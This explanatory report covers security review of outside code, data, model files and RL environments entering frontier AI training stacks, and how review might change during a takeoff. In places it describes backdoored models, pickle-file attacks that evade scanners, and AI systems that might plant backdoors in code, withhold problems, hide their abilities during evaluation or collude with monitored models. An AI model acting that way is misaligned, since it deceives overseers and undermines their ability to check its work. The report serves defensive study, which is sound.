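# Security review of outside code, data and model files entering frontier AI training systems

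## What enters a training stack from outside, and what a security review checks

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each has a training stack, which is the code, data, models, hardware and services it uses to train and test models. Outsiders made much of that stack. For example, volunteers maintain free software that the training code runs on, and startups sell practice tasks for models to learn from. An outside artifact is any code, dataset, model file or training environment that a developer brings into its stack but did not make itself. A security review is the set of checks and approvals the artifact must pass before anyone may use it.

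The reviews take time. If AI progress became very fast, developers might tighten them, waive them, fall behind on them or hand them to AI systems, and observers disagree about which to expect. Much of the disagreement is about what a reviewer can find out about a file and how long that takes.

### What comes in, and where

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* is joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published in October 2025. It divides what an AI developer brings in from outside into six components: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

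Outside software is part of a training stack from the start. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), explains that engineers seldom write training code from scratch. They build on libraries such as PyTorch or JAX, which spread the computation over many specialised chips. A library usually needs other packages, called its dependencies, and an installer often fetches these automatically, along with their own dependencies. In some programs, one common logging package was as many as twelve layers of dependencies down, so an engineer who approves a single package may be letting in others whose names she has never seen.

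Datasets enter before training begins, and later as labelled examples for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower task) and as test material. Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change how the model behaves. An attacker can plant these examples before the developer downloads the data or while staff are cleaning it, and a malicious labeller can do much the same by mislabelling examples.

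Companies that train their own models may also import model files from outside. Developers can use one model to label or filter data for another, or to generate synthetic examples, and many AI projects start from somebody else's pretrained model because training from scratch is expensive. Such a model arrives as a serialized model file, which is a trained model saved to disk so that another program can load it. Some of these files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run code. Prompt templates and configuration files often come in the same bundle, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that the usual integrity checks rarely cover them.

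Developers also buy reinforcement learning (RL) environments. In RL, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. An environment consists of the task, the software in which the model attempts it and the automatic grader that scores each attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe examples such as a copy of a spreadsheet program with the task of building a pivot table. Vendors often ship an environment as a Docker container, which bundles a program with the supporting files it needs, so one purchase can bring in a set of dependencies. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often reach six or seven figures a quarter. Developers use environments mainly for training but also for benchmarking, and they keep successful attempts as fine-tuning examples. A flaw in an environment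 can therefore reach a model in more than one way. A grader that rewards the wrong behaviour trains the model to repeat it, whether the flaw is accidental or deliberate.

A review also has to cover hosted services, though they are not strictly artifacts because the developer may receive no files. Outside companies run evaluations of unreleased models, rent out computing capacity and recruit the people who rate a model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of people with access through Anthropic's feedback platforms at roughly 50,000, and outside vendors vetted them. The developer may never see a service's code, but it can examine the vendor's security practices and write audit rights into the contract, both of which NCSC-NZ recommends.

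### Theft and sabotage

A malicious artifact can do two kinds of harm. In theft, an attacker takes something out of the training stack: passwords and other credentials, trade secrets, or the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A compromised dependency of PyTorch, for instance, carried off SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other machines. In sabotage the attacker changes what the developer is building, by altering code, poisoning data or supplying a model with a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model or program that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. (Security engineers also use the word for a concealed way into a computer.)

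One file can serve both purposes. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, some of the malicious models found on public sites in 2023 and early 2024 could send data out, and some could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine.

Theft and sabotage need different defences. If a machine cannot send anything to the internet, malicious code cannot send stolen keys out, even if a reviewer missed the code. Blocking internet access does not stop sabotage, because the developer carries the damage into the next model it trains. Ordinary data security also covers theft better than sabotage. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) recommends existing protections such as encryption where they suffice, and gives the backdoored model as its example of a risk that may need new ones.

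Reviewers also look for flaws that programmers introduced by accident, because an attacker could exploit them later.

### Four questions a reviewer can ask

Provenance is evidence of who made an artifact and how. The strongest form is a signed record that a protected build system writes while it makes the artifact, so that nobody can edit the record afterwards without detection. Outside artifacts often come with much less. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that provenance information on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets, is widely incomplete and rarely carries a cryptographic signature. The name on a download page may also belong to the person who uploaded the model rather than the person who trained it.

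Integrity checks provide evidence that an artifact has not changed since its maker released it. The usual tools are digital signatures and checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. According to *Sentry* (2025), a signature establishes that nobody tampered with the artifact on its way to the user. NCSC-NZ warn that such checks compare a file with its source, so they cannot detect changes that someone made before publication.

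Inspection means finding out what a component contains by reading code, scanning files, sampling data and testing models. It works best on ordinary software, which an expert can read or at least reverse-engineer. Datasets are often too large and change too often for people to review them with confidence. Models are even harder to inspect, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, and testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. Researchers have shown that a maliciously trained model can pass standard validation and still behave as an attacker intended on inputs the attacker chose.

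A security review also checks what an artifact could reach if it proved malicious. Containment limits the harm by running the artifact on a sealed machine with few permissions and no route to the internet. This is the only part of the review that requires no knowledge of the artifact, because the answer depends on the developer's own systems. But containment fails if the environment is misconfigured, and another organization may run that environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a misconfigured outside testing environment once gave Claude models access to the internet. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company's later measures included blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters.

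Suppose a respected university group releases a dataset of a million customer-service conversations. The signature is genuine, which confirms the provenance, and the checksum matches, which confirms the integrity. But a month before the release, a student on the project planted two hundred poisoned conversations, and the signature covers those along with the rest. A reviewer who reads a random sample of five hundred conversations will probably see none of the poisoned ones. Storing the data on an isolated machine is sensible, and it protects everything except the model that later trains on the data. Conversely, a small, unsigned package from an anonymous author may be harmless, and it may be reasonable to use it inside a sealed machine.

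### An outside monitoring tool at the gate

In an invented example, a four-person nonprofit has built a monitor that reads the activity logs of AI agents and flags signs that an agent is doing something its operators did not ask for. The monitor is an outside safety tool, meaning a monitor, evaluation, dataset or training method for AI safety that comes from outside the developer that would use it. It ships as a Python library, a small model file that does the flagging, and a test dataset of logs with the bad behaviour marked. A safety researcher at a frontier developer files a request to use it during the next training run.

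Job titles and procedures differ between companies, but the approvals might fall out like this.

| What needs approval | Who approves | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Python library | A software security engineer, and a second engineer who reads the code separately | Who maintains the library and its dependencies, and does the code do anything its documentation leaves out? |
| Model file | A machine-learning security engineer | Can loading this file run code? Who trained the model, and from what starting point? |
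| Test dataset | A data manager, with a company lawyer | Where did the logs come from, may we use them, and has anyone tampered with them? |
| The installed tool | The engineer responsible for the computing cluster | What can the tool read, and where can it send what it reads? |
| The remaining risk | The head of the training run | Is the tool worth the doubts that are left? |

Having a second reader follows a practice that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe at Google, where several people must approve a code change before it reaches production. They also advise treating the publisher of any outside model as untrusted.

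The library passes review with one objection, that a dependency belongs to a three-week-old account. The nonprofit replaces that dependency with a better-known one. The model file arrives as a pickle, which could run code when loaded, so the machine-learning engineer asks for a version in a format that stores only weights. This largely removes that risk, but the model could still have a backdoor. Someone could have trained the monitor to flag everything it should, except when a log contains a certain phrase.

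Running the monitor on the test dataset may not reveal such a blind spot, because the dataset came from the same four people. NCSC-NZ notes that a performance comparison is invalid if the reference data are compromised too. So the engineer writes her own test logs. She finds no blind spot with them, but this is only mildly reassuring because she does not know the phrase. Meanwhile, the data manager keeps the nonprofit's dataset on an isolated machine and scans it there for malicious content, including text that a model might mistake for an instruction.

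The hardest conversation is with the cluster engineer, because the monitor must read the agents' logs, which may contain source code or credentials. She gives it a read-only copy of the logs, no internet connection, and a single channel for sending alerts to staff. These restrictions remove most of the theft risk but do little about sabotage, because the monitor can still cause harm by staying silent when it should send an alert. The head of the training run has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If he approves the monitor, the approval covers only this version, and next month's release will need its own review.

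### Takeoff, waivers and lapses

A takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say that years of advances could be compressed into months or less, but that the evidence is preliminary and mixed.

That sort of pressure can weaken a review through waivers or lapses. A waiver is an explicit decision to let an artifact in without a check that the rules require. For example, the head of the training run might sign a note saying that the monitor may start on Monday without the fresh test logs, and an auditor can find that note later. A lapse occurs when a check is still officially required but is skipped, rushed or overwhelmed in practice. If the second engineer approves three thousand lines of code in four minutes because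 forty other requests are waiting, the record looks the same as if he had read them.

Faster AI research strains review mainly because each day of checking holds up more progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation of AI research, if returns to research effort held up and no other bottleneck appeared, a year's worth of progress at today's pace could eventually take about five weeks. A two-week review would then hold up between four and five months' worth of progress at today's pace. Delays already matter to developers. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The amount of material to review may also grow while the number of people able to review it does not. By Anthropic's figures, AI systems'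 share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research may lose the opportunity and the skill to spot problems in it. Safeguards can add delays too. Signing the very large files that save a model's progress during training can slow work down, and Google's signing library leaves that step off by default. Reviewers may still have some spare time, because a large training run can take three months or more, and they could spend those months on artifacts meant for the next run. That would not help with the nonprofit's monitor, which is of no use to this run if the approval arrives after the run has finished.

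## Four views of what happens to review when AI progress speeds up

Writers on AI takeoff have argued mostly about larger questions than security review, such as whether a foreign state will steal a frontier model or whether any company would pause. Some make specific demands about outside software. Others never mention it, and applying their arguments to review requires an inference they might not endorse.

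The arguments also point to a fourth outcome, besides tighter review, waivers and lapses, and automation. Review might become uneven, with waivers granted for whatever makes models more capable while outside safety tools wait a long time for review.

### Review tightens

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, starts from the value of what a thief could take. A finished model is a file, and anyone who copies it gets the result of the money and talent that went into it. He thinks the algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs behind a model, could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. RAND, an American research organization, found that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a reason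 to take his estimate seriously. Aschenbrenner worries most that, just before a takeoff, China would steal a model that can do AI research and use it to start a takeoff of its own.

He also treats outside software as a way for attackers to get in. His list of what states and lesser attackers have already done includes slipping malicious code into updates of dependencies used by leading technology companies and the US government. He therefore thinks developers will need strict limits on external dependencies, among other measures.

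*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes how such limits might grow. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each could probably stop. Requirements for outside software rise sharply from SL3 to SL5.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of outside software |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An inventory of all software, and suppliers as secure as the developer itself |
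| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Only programs on an approved list may run, and all software meets a published standard for provenance |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Strong limits on suppliers, for example only software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

At SL5, a reviewer would hardly need to examine the monitoring tool from the earlier example before rejecting it, because a four-person nonprofit without a security team is unlikely to count as an extremely reliable source.

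RAND designed these levels to prevent theft of model weights and did not cover the integrity of models. A developer could meet every software requirement in the table and still train on a poisoned dataset. The case for stricter review of data also depends on a threat of sabotage, which Dean (2025) describes in *Security Forecast*. His forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build very powerful AI. In the forecast, the two countries make minor attempts at data poisoning in 2026 and attack each other's AI projects much more aggressively in 2027. By December 2027, American sabotage is slowing China's AI research by 40%, and Chinese sabotage is slowing America's by 5%.

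Aschenbrenner concedes that a company that slowed itself by 10% for the sake of security might lose to rivals that did not. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, since the whole country would be better off if every company accepted the delay. He predicts that the US government will eventually find the situation unbearable and demand a crackdown, perhaps only on the brink of superintelligence. In Dean's scenario, the government steps in to help after China steals the leading American company's weights in early 2027, and the company reaches SL5 for its weights by the end of the year.

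The prediction about government is the weakest part of this case. Dean polled security professionals at workshops, and their answers support only part of his scenario. Of 27 respondents at one workshop, 17 agreed that no company would achieve SL5 without government help and either a legal requirement or a strong incentive. That shows why the state would have to act, but not that it will. In another poll, ten people estimated about a one-in-three chance that, if the government learned China had stolen a strong hacking model, it would intervene urgently to bring security up to SL5 within six months. Dean assumed it would take twelve. Both groups were small, and their members chose to attend workshops on AI security, so they probably take the threat more seriously than officials do.

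*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 and finds no sign that the government will compel them to go further. Dean expected the leading American company to reach SL3 during 2026. His forecast has held up so far, but only for the stage he thought companies would reach without the state. *Against Aschenbrenner* raises the further objection that Aschenbrenner's account of national security is performative, meaning that it helps bring about the dangerous world it claims to describe. If so, whether a crackdown happens depends partly on how many officials come to believe him.

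Security experts also disagree about whether the strictest measures are worth having. Some experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company that wanted to stop at SL3 could therefore find respectable experts who agree with it. The interviewees disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most.

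In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force describes a group of about 40 people from across the industry that is working to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. Developers might not take up that option. If they adopted SL5 only during a takeoff, anything that had entered the training stack during the preceding years of looser review would still be there.

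### Companies waive review or let it lapse

Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, asks how much delay a company would accept for safety. He defines a high-assurance safety case as an auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. As a rough standard, he suggests a total risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If, within four years, developers build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, he gives them less than a 20% chance of making such a case.

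One of his reasons is that the safety case would very likely require SL5 security, which he doubts any company could reach in four years, particularly without "a crippling tax on productivity".

Greenblatt also doesn't expect companies to wait until they are ready. Waiting would probably take many years, and a company that paused alone would lose its place at the frontier. To stay competitive, even a cautious developer has to spend its money and time much as its rivals do, which leaves room for only short delays. Its leaders may also believe staying ahead is the responsible choice, because a leading company can use its models to reduce the risks other companies create. Greenblatt largely agrees when the company really is more responsible than its rivals. He thinks companies would probably carry on even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe every year.

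He does not discuss outside code, so the rest of the argument is a reconstruction. A company that will not wait for a safety case is unlikely to hold up a training run for a package from an unfamiliar maintainer. The head of the run can see exactly what the company loses by waiting, and will be tempted to sign a waiver if the rules allow it. If they do not, requests pile up for the same few reviewers, who start to skim.

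*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for the second possibility. It describes an "adaptation lag", in which safety and governance measures fall behind quickly changing capabilities because developers cannot test and introduce new protocols fast enough. It also warns that competition may push companies to hand most software research to AI agents, which could compromise the AI supply chain in ways that are hard to notice and reverse. The paper is mainly concerned with sabotage by the agents themselves, but a company that no longer follows what its agents put into the training stack would probably miss an outsider's additions too.

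Greenblatt is writing about pauses of years, and it is doubtful that his argument extends to delays of days. He expects companies to tolerate short delays and to spend a small or moderate share of their resources on safety, and a two-day scan fits easily within those limits.

Poor security also hurts the company itself, unlike a risk that falls mostly on the rest of the world. Aschenbrenner gives the example of quantitative trading firms, which manage to keep their secrets even though their staff could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. Dean argues that faster AI research strengthens a company's motive to protect itself, because a lead compounds once AI helps to build better AI. He expects that to be reason enough for American companies to reach SL3.

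A simple calculation shows how the two pressures compare. Suppose that research runs *s* times as fast as it does today, and that a review holds up work for *d* weeks. The delay costs *s* × *d* weeks of progress at today's pace. Now suppose that the company is *T* weeks ahead of a rival, and that a theft would wipe out its lead. The theft would cost it *s* × *T* weeks of progress. If the review lowers the chance of the theft by *p*, it is worth the delay when

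*p* × *T* > *d*.

The speed of research cancels out because it increases the harm from delay and the value of the lead in the same proportion. With a lead of 26 weeks, a two-week review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft by about eight percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a check on one package. A two-hour scan has to lower it by only about 0.05 percentage points.

So faster progress does not by itself make review less worthwhile, but shorter leads would. With a six-week lead, the two-week review would have to cut the chance of theft by a third to justify the delay. But as Aschenbrenner argues, each check would be more valuable if a foreign state were trying harder to get in. The calculation leaves out sabotage and the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else. It also assumes that managers will properly weigh a possible theft against an immediate delay,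 and many will not.

### AI systems do the reviewing

A company would have less reason to skip review if review took almost no time. Hobbhahn (2025) argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that developers should start now to automate safety work, in which he includes computer security. Companies are going to automate the work that makes models more capable, so safety work will fall further behind if it remains manual.

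He distinguishes between automating research, where the AI needs good ideas of its own, and automating a pipeline, where it carries out a procedure that people have already designed. He doubts the models of early 2025 could do much research, but he thinks they could already run many safety pipelines. Later, when one AI system is about as productive as a top human researcher, a company could run thousands of copies at once. Each copy would be no more capable than one person, so he hopes the company could still monitor and control it.

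Hobbhahn wants developers to build the pipelines before each new model arrives, so that they can immediately use the model in them to make its successor safer. The preparation includes testing whether a model hides its abilities during evaluation and whether it would collude with the model it is supposed to monitor.

Much of package review is the sort of procedure Hobbhahn has in mind, though he does not describe AI systems reviewing or rewriting outside code, and on computer security he only refers readers to another essay. An AI reviewer could list the dependencies, compare the code with its documentation, run the package on a sealed machine and report anything odd. Because many copies can work at the same time, forty waiting requests need not take much longer than one.

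AI labour could also make some reviews unnecessary. If an AI system can write a small library in an afternoon, the developer does not need to import one from a stranger. This would make it much easier to meet RAND's SL5 limits on suppliers. Automation might then make tighter rules practical, and Aschenbrenner's crackdown would slow development less than he fears. AI labour would help less with datasets that record what real people did or said, since nobody can rewrite those from a specification.

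Hobbhahn accepts that some things would stay slow. Improving physical security and changing an organization's habits can each take months or years. A safety method that needs a lot of computing power, when every team wants more of it, will also need political support inside the company.

Critics mostly attack the assumption that a company could trust the AI doing the work. Dean says a highly capable AI with its own aims might put backdoors into security code that people asked it to write, and that AI-written code might by then be most of the security code in use. With such an AI, a company that had it rewrite a stranger's library would have to worry about the AI instead of the stranger. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies may want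 AI to help decide which internal models need stronger protection, but warns that the models might collude.

Greenblatt roughly estimates how much AI labour could help. He imagines a year with AI systems that triple the rate of research and development, then a year with systems that multiply it by ten. He halves the benefit to account for integration delays, safety measures and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. This leaves about six extra years' worth of work, on assumptions he calls quite optimistic. About five of the six come from the more capable systems, and the company would first need a strong argument that those systems were not sabotaging their work. He also points out that security work may be harder to check than capabilities work, and that much of it involves physical tasks or dealing with people.

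Hobbhahn rejects simply asking a very capable AI to solve alignment, partly because nobody would know whether to trust it. He proposes that developers either first establish that they can trust a model as a monitor, or have a smaller model they already trust watch the larger one.

AI review may work better for packages than for open-ended research. An older, well-tested model can read Python, and an engineer can check any line it flags as suspicious. Packages that the model passes are harder to check. If it missed or withheld a problem, the engineer has no flagged line to examine and would have to repeat the review to find it. A company can reduce this risk by giving the same package to several models, though models that share training data may miss the same problems.

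### Review becomes uneven

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers a company divided over risk, whereas each of the earlier arguments treats a company as having a single attitude to it. Shlegeris imagines an AI company in a hurry, whose leaders profess concern about the dangers of AI but do not take misaligned models seriously. Ten employees do take them seriously and are free to try things, as people often are in a startup. But they have little influence, and the company will put up with them only as long as that is easier than firing them.

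Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having about 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also can't make colleagues' work harder, or those colleagues will have them removed. The ten can make a method as complicated as they like if only their own team has to deal with the complexity.

He expects that many more people who worry about catastrophic risk will be outside such a company than inside it. He therefore urges outsiders to produce safety research that the ten can import. He suggests that if the company is well ahead of its rivals, more responsible companies lagging behind should perhaps prioritize such research over reducing the risks from their own AI.

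Shlegeris does not mention security review or waivers, but anything of this kind that arrives as code, data or a model file is an outside artifact. The rest is a reconstruction, based on who asks for the artifact. A request needs a sponsor inside the company who will answer the reviewers' questions and press them when the review stalls. When a vendor offers an RL environment that should improve the next model's coding, the sponsor may be the head of the training run, who can also accept any risk the reviewers leave unresolved. The sponsor of the nonprofit's monitoring tool is one of the ten. Her request takes time from the cluster engineer and the data manager, who gain nothing from it, so the tool can miss the training run even if nobody opposes it.

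Requiring the same checks for every artifact would not prevent this, because one artifact could still wait three days for a reviewer while another waits two months.

Some readers thought Shlegeris was too optimistic about the ten. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, objected that almost everything useful affects other people's work. He also thought their share of computing power would probably be closer to 0.3%. If he is right, the ten will have to use up goodwill on nearly every tool they import. He allowed that they might manage to monitor the company's internal AI systems after the fact, which would make some people's work harder, but probably only slightly. The nonprofit's tool works in much this way, since it reads a copy of the agents' logs and sends alerts. That makes it an unusually easy case, and a safety tool that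 had to run inside the training code would be harder to import.

One objection to this picture is that many outside safety tools will have better sponsors. Shlegeris describes one kind of company, and in the same discussion he says that Anthropic has many people who would try to implement reasonable safety techniques. Another commenter pointed out that some safety measures improve the product, for example by catching jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). The product team can sponsor a tool like that. The prediction of uneven review is strongest for tools with no commercial use, at companies where few people care about the risks those tools address.

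Tighter security could make matters worse for those tools. Dean expects the number of people with access to the leading American company's most important secrets to fall from about 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 300 by April 2027 and 100 by December 2027, as the company fires people and keeps information within small groups. Some of the remaining 100 might be safety researchers. But an employee who does not know how the next training run works would struggle to say which outside tool would fit it, or who needs to approve the tool. A company could tighten its rules for good reasons and unintentionally leave outside safety tools with no sponsor.

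### Where the disagreement is factual

More than one of these predictions could come true at the same company. It might block unfamiliar packages, approve an environment it badly wants with little review, and have AI systems read everything else. But the predictions rest on different factual assumptions, and evidence on five questions would help decide between them.

1. Does inspection work? If a careful reader can find malicious code or a hidden behaviour, a company loses something real when it signs a waiver. If no amount of care would reveal it, a thorough review and a skimmed one let in the same artifacts, and the only way to tighten is to keep more of them out. The answer may differ between code and models, which Google Cloud describes as too opaque for manual review.

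2. What do the rules allow? It matters who may grant a waiver, whether anyone outside the training team has to agree, and whether a government can compel a check that the company would rather drop. The case for tightening depends on rules that still bind when they become expensive.

3. How long does review take? On the calculation above, a company with a six-month lead has good reason to run a two-hour scan and a weak one to wait two weeks for a single package. Averages can mislead here, because the prediction of uneven review is about which artifacts wait longest.

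4. Can AI systems do it? They would have to catch attacks that somebody designed to escape them, and to do so without raising so many false alarms that people become the bottleneck again. The company would also need grounds for believing them when they report that a package is clean.

5. How have developers behaved when speed and security conflicted? Greenblatt and Shlegeris both expect competition to squeeze out costly precautions. A company that repeatedly accepted long delays for the sake of security would count against them, and one that dropped a check to meet a release date would count in their favour.

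## Can a review tell whether a model file is safe to load?

Researchers have tried inspection tools on hundreds of real model files, so these files are a good place to start when asking whether inspection works. The tests cover only whether a file is safe to load, meaning that opening it does nothing except put the model into memory. A file that is safe to load can still have a backdoor in its weights, which these tools do not address.

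Almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face are pickle files, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). It reports that about 45% of the site's popular repositories, those with at least 1,000 downloads a month, contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories that were new between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023. Makers of new models seem to be moving to other formats, but the older files are still there and people still download them. Some new pickle files are also very popular, including one from OpenAI in the later sample that had 7.2 million downloads a month.

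### Why loading a pickle file can run code

In memory, a trained model is a set of nested objects. It contains layers, and each layer has a name and an array of weights. When a program saves the model with pickle, it writes a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. A program that loads the file carries out the instructions one at a time.

Python does this with a simple stack machine, which keeps a pile of items and works mostly on whatever is at the top. It has 68 kinds of instruction, by the count of Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, and most only create or arrange data. Rebuilding one layer might go roughly like this:

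1. Import a named function from a Python library, in this case one that turns stored numbers into an array, and put it on the stack.
2. Put the location of the stored numbers and the dimensions of the layer on top of it.
3. Gather those items into a single bundle of inputs.
4. Call the function with that bundle, and leave the resulting array on the stack.
5. Add the array to the model's dictionary of layers.
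6. Stop, and return the finished model to the program that asked for it.

The danger is in steps 1 and 4. Pickle needs them because it can save almost any Python object, including kinds its designers didn't know about. A programmer who defines a new kind of object can specify a function that rebuilds it. Pickle writes the function's name and inputs into the file, and the loader later calls the function.

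The standard loader does not restrict which functions a file can name. An attacker can therefore write a file that names a function for running operating-system commands and supplies the command to run. Loading the file runs that command with all the permissions of the program that loaded it, even if the victim never uses the model. Security researchers have warned about this publicly since 2011.

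Some instructions can also alter objects outside the model, such as a table that Python uses when it carries out a later import. A reviewer who reads each instruction separately may then misjudge what the later one will do. Qin and colleagues found a way for attackers to exploit one such table and built two test files to demonstrate it. ModelScan, a widely used scanner, missed both files.

### How safetensors differs

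Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to avoid this problem. A safetensors file begins with an eight-byte number that gives the length of the header. The header is written in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data, and lists each array's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

Suppose the nonprofit's monitor has a layer of 1,000 by 500 weights, at two bytes each. The header gives the layer's name, its dimensions and its position in the data, bytes 0 to 1,000,000. The loader checks that the sizes agree and copies the numbers into an array. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a hostile file can exploit only a bug in the loader. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the format and that experts consider it secure.

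The drawback is that safetensors stores only weights, whereas a pickle file can carry the whole model. Someone still has to supply the code that defines how the layers fit together. For a common design, that code is already in a library the developer uses. For an unusual one, it may be a Python script from the model's maker, which can be unsafe to run even if the weights are safe to load.

A repository may also contain both safetensors and pickle files. Makers often keep a pickle version of the weights for people with older software, and some fine-tuned versions of well-known language models include an extra pickle file that records the training settings. A developer that wants the protection of safetensors has to refuse every pickle file in the repository, because checking only the main weights file would miss the others.

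### Why a list of dangerous functions fails

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools, including an open-source scanner called Picklescan. Picklescan reads a file's instructions without running them, lists the functions they would import, and checks the names against a blocklist of dangerous functions and a list of harmless ones. If a name is on neither list, the user sees a caution and has to decide what to do.

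A blocklist protects users only if it is complete. Trail of Bits, a security company that makes a rival tool, argues in its announcement *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that a complete list is impossible because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. Python has only a few basic functions for running commands, but many libraries have functions that call them, and an attacker can name one of those instead. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found 133 functions that could serve this purpose, and 89% of them got past even the best scanner.

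A scanner must also find the pickle data before it can check it. AI frameworks pack models into archives and compress them, and a scanner that unpacks a file differently from the framework may miss the dangerous part. Liu and colleagues identified 22 routes by which five frameworks could end up loading pickle data. Existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, they attribute the variety to ordinary needs, such as shrinking files of several gigabytes and supporting older software. Framework developers therefore have good reasons to keep creating new routes, even if scanner makers add the missing ones.

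Attackers had already used a gap of this kind. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanning had not flagged as unsafe. Each file began with malicious instructions that opened a connection through which an attacker could control the victim's machine, and the rest of the file was broken.

To see why this worked, ReversingLabs made a pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk, then damaged the file near its end. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python also reported an error when it loaded the file, but only after writing the text. Picklescan assumed the file was valid, whereas Python ran each instruction in turn until it reached one it could not read.

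Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an attack on particular victims. PyTorch's ordinary loading function could not open them because they used an unusual type of compression. The models are good evidence that attackers study the scanner, but they don't show as clearly that anyone was harmed.

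Blocklists also stop harmless files, because a function's name does not show what a file uses it for. Python's getattr function, for example, fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but files for YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, use it to reassemble the model. Qin and colleagues examined all 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. All were harmless, and most were YOLO models.

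### Allowing only approved functions

A restricted loader imports only functions on an approved list, so nobody needs to foresee every dangerous function. PyTorch's restricted loader, weights-only mode, has been the default since version 2.6.

Kellas and colleagues measured how much this mode would block. They took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 repositories that offered models only in pickle, and were able to analyse 1,426. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function outside the approved list. This is a share of repositories, and the share of individual files that the loader would reject could be quite different. The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

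People who want to use a model that the loader rejects can easily turn the protection off. The maintainers of Flair, a language-processing library, did this for all their users because Flair's own models would not load otherwise. An engineer who loads a model through Flair may not know that the protection is off.

The loader can also have flaws. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a file run commands even in weights-only mode. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw, in versions before 2.10.0, that could let a malicious file corrupt memory and perhaps run code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the official record of the same flaw, listed no known exploitation at the end of January 2026. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun,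 2026) reports an attack that got past weights-only mode and had a 63% success rate at evading ten scanners. Weights-only mode is much harder to evade than a blocklist, but a reviewer who relies on it has to know which version of PyTorch the training cluster is running.

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, tries to block fewer harmless models by writing separate lists of allowed functions for each library. It starts from the library's definition of a model and searches the source code for every type of object that such a model could contain. It then derives the functions that loading the model should need. One list covers the functions that a file may import, and a shorter one covers those it may call. If a file imports something unexpected, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it.

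The PickleBall paper tested its tool and weights-only mode on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. Both stopped every malicious model, but PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, against 62.3% for weights-only mode. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write the rules for a library, and enforcing them slowed loading by less than 3% on average.

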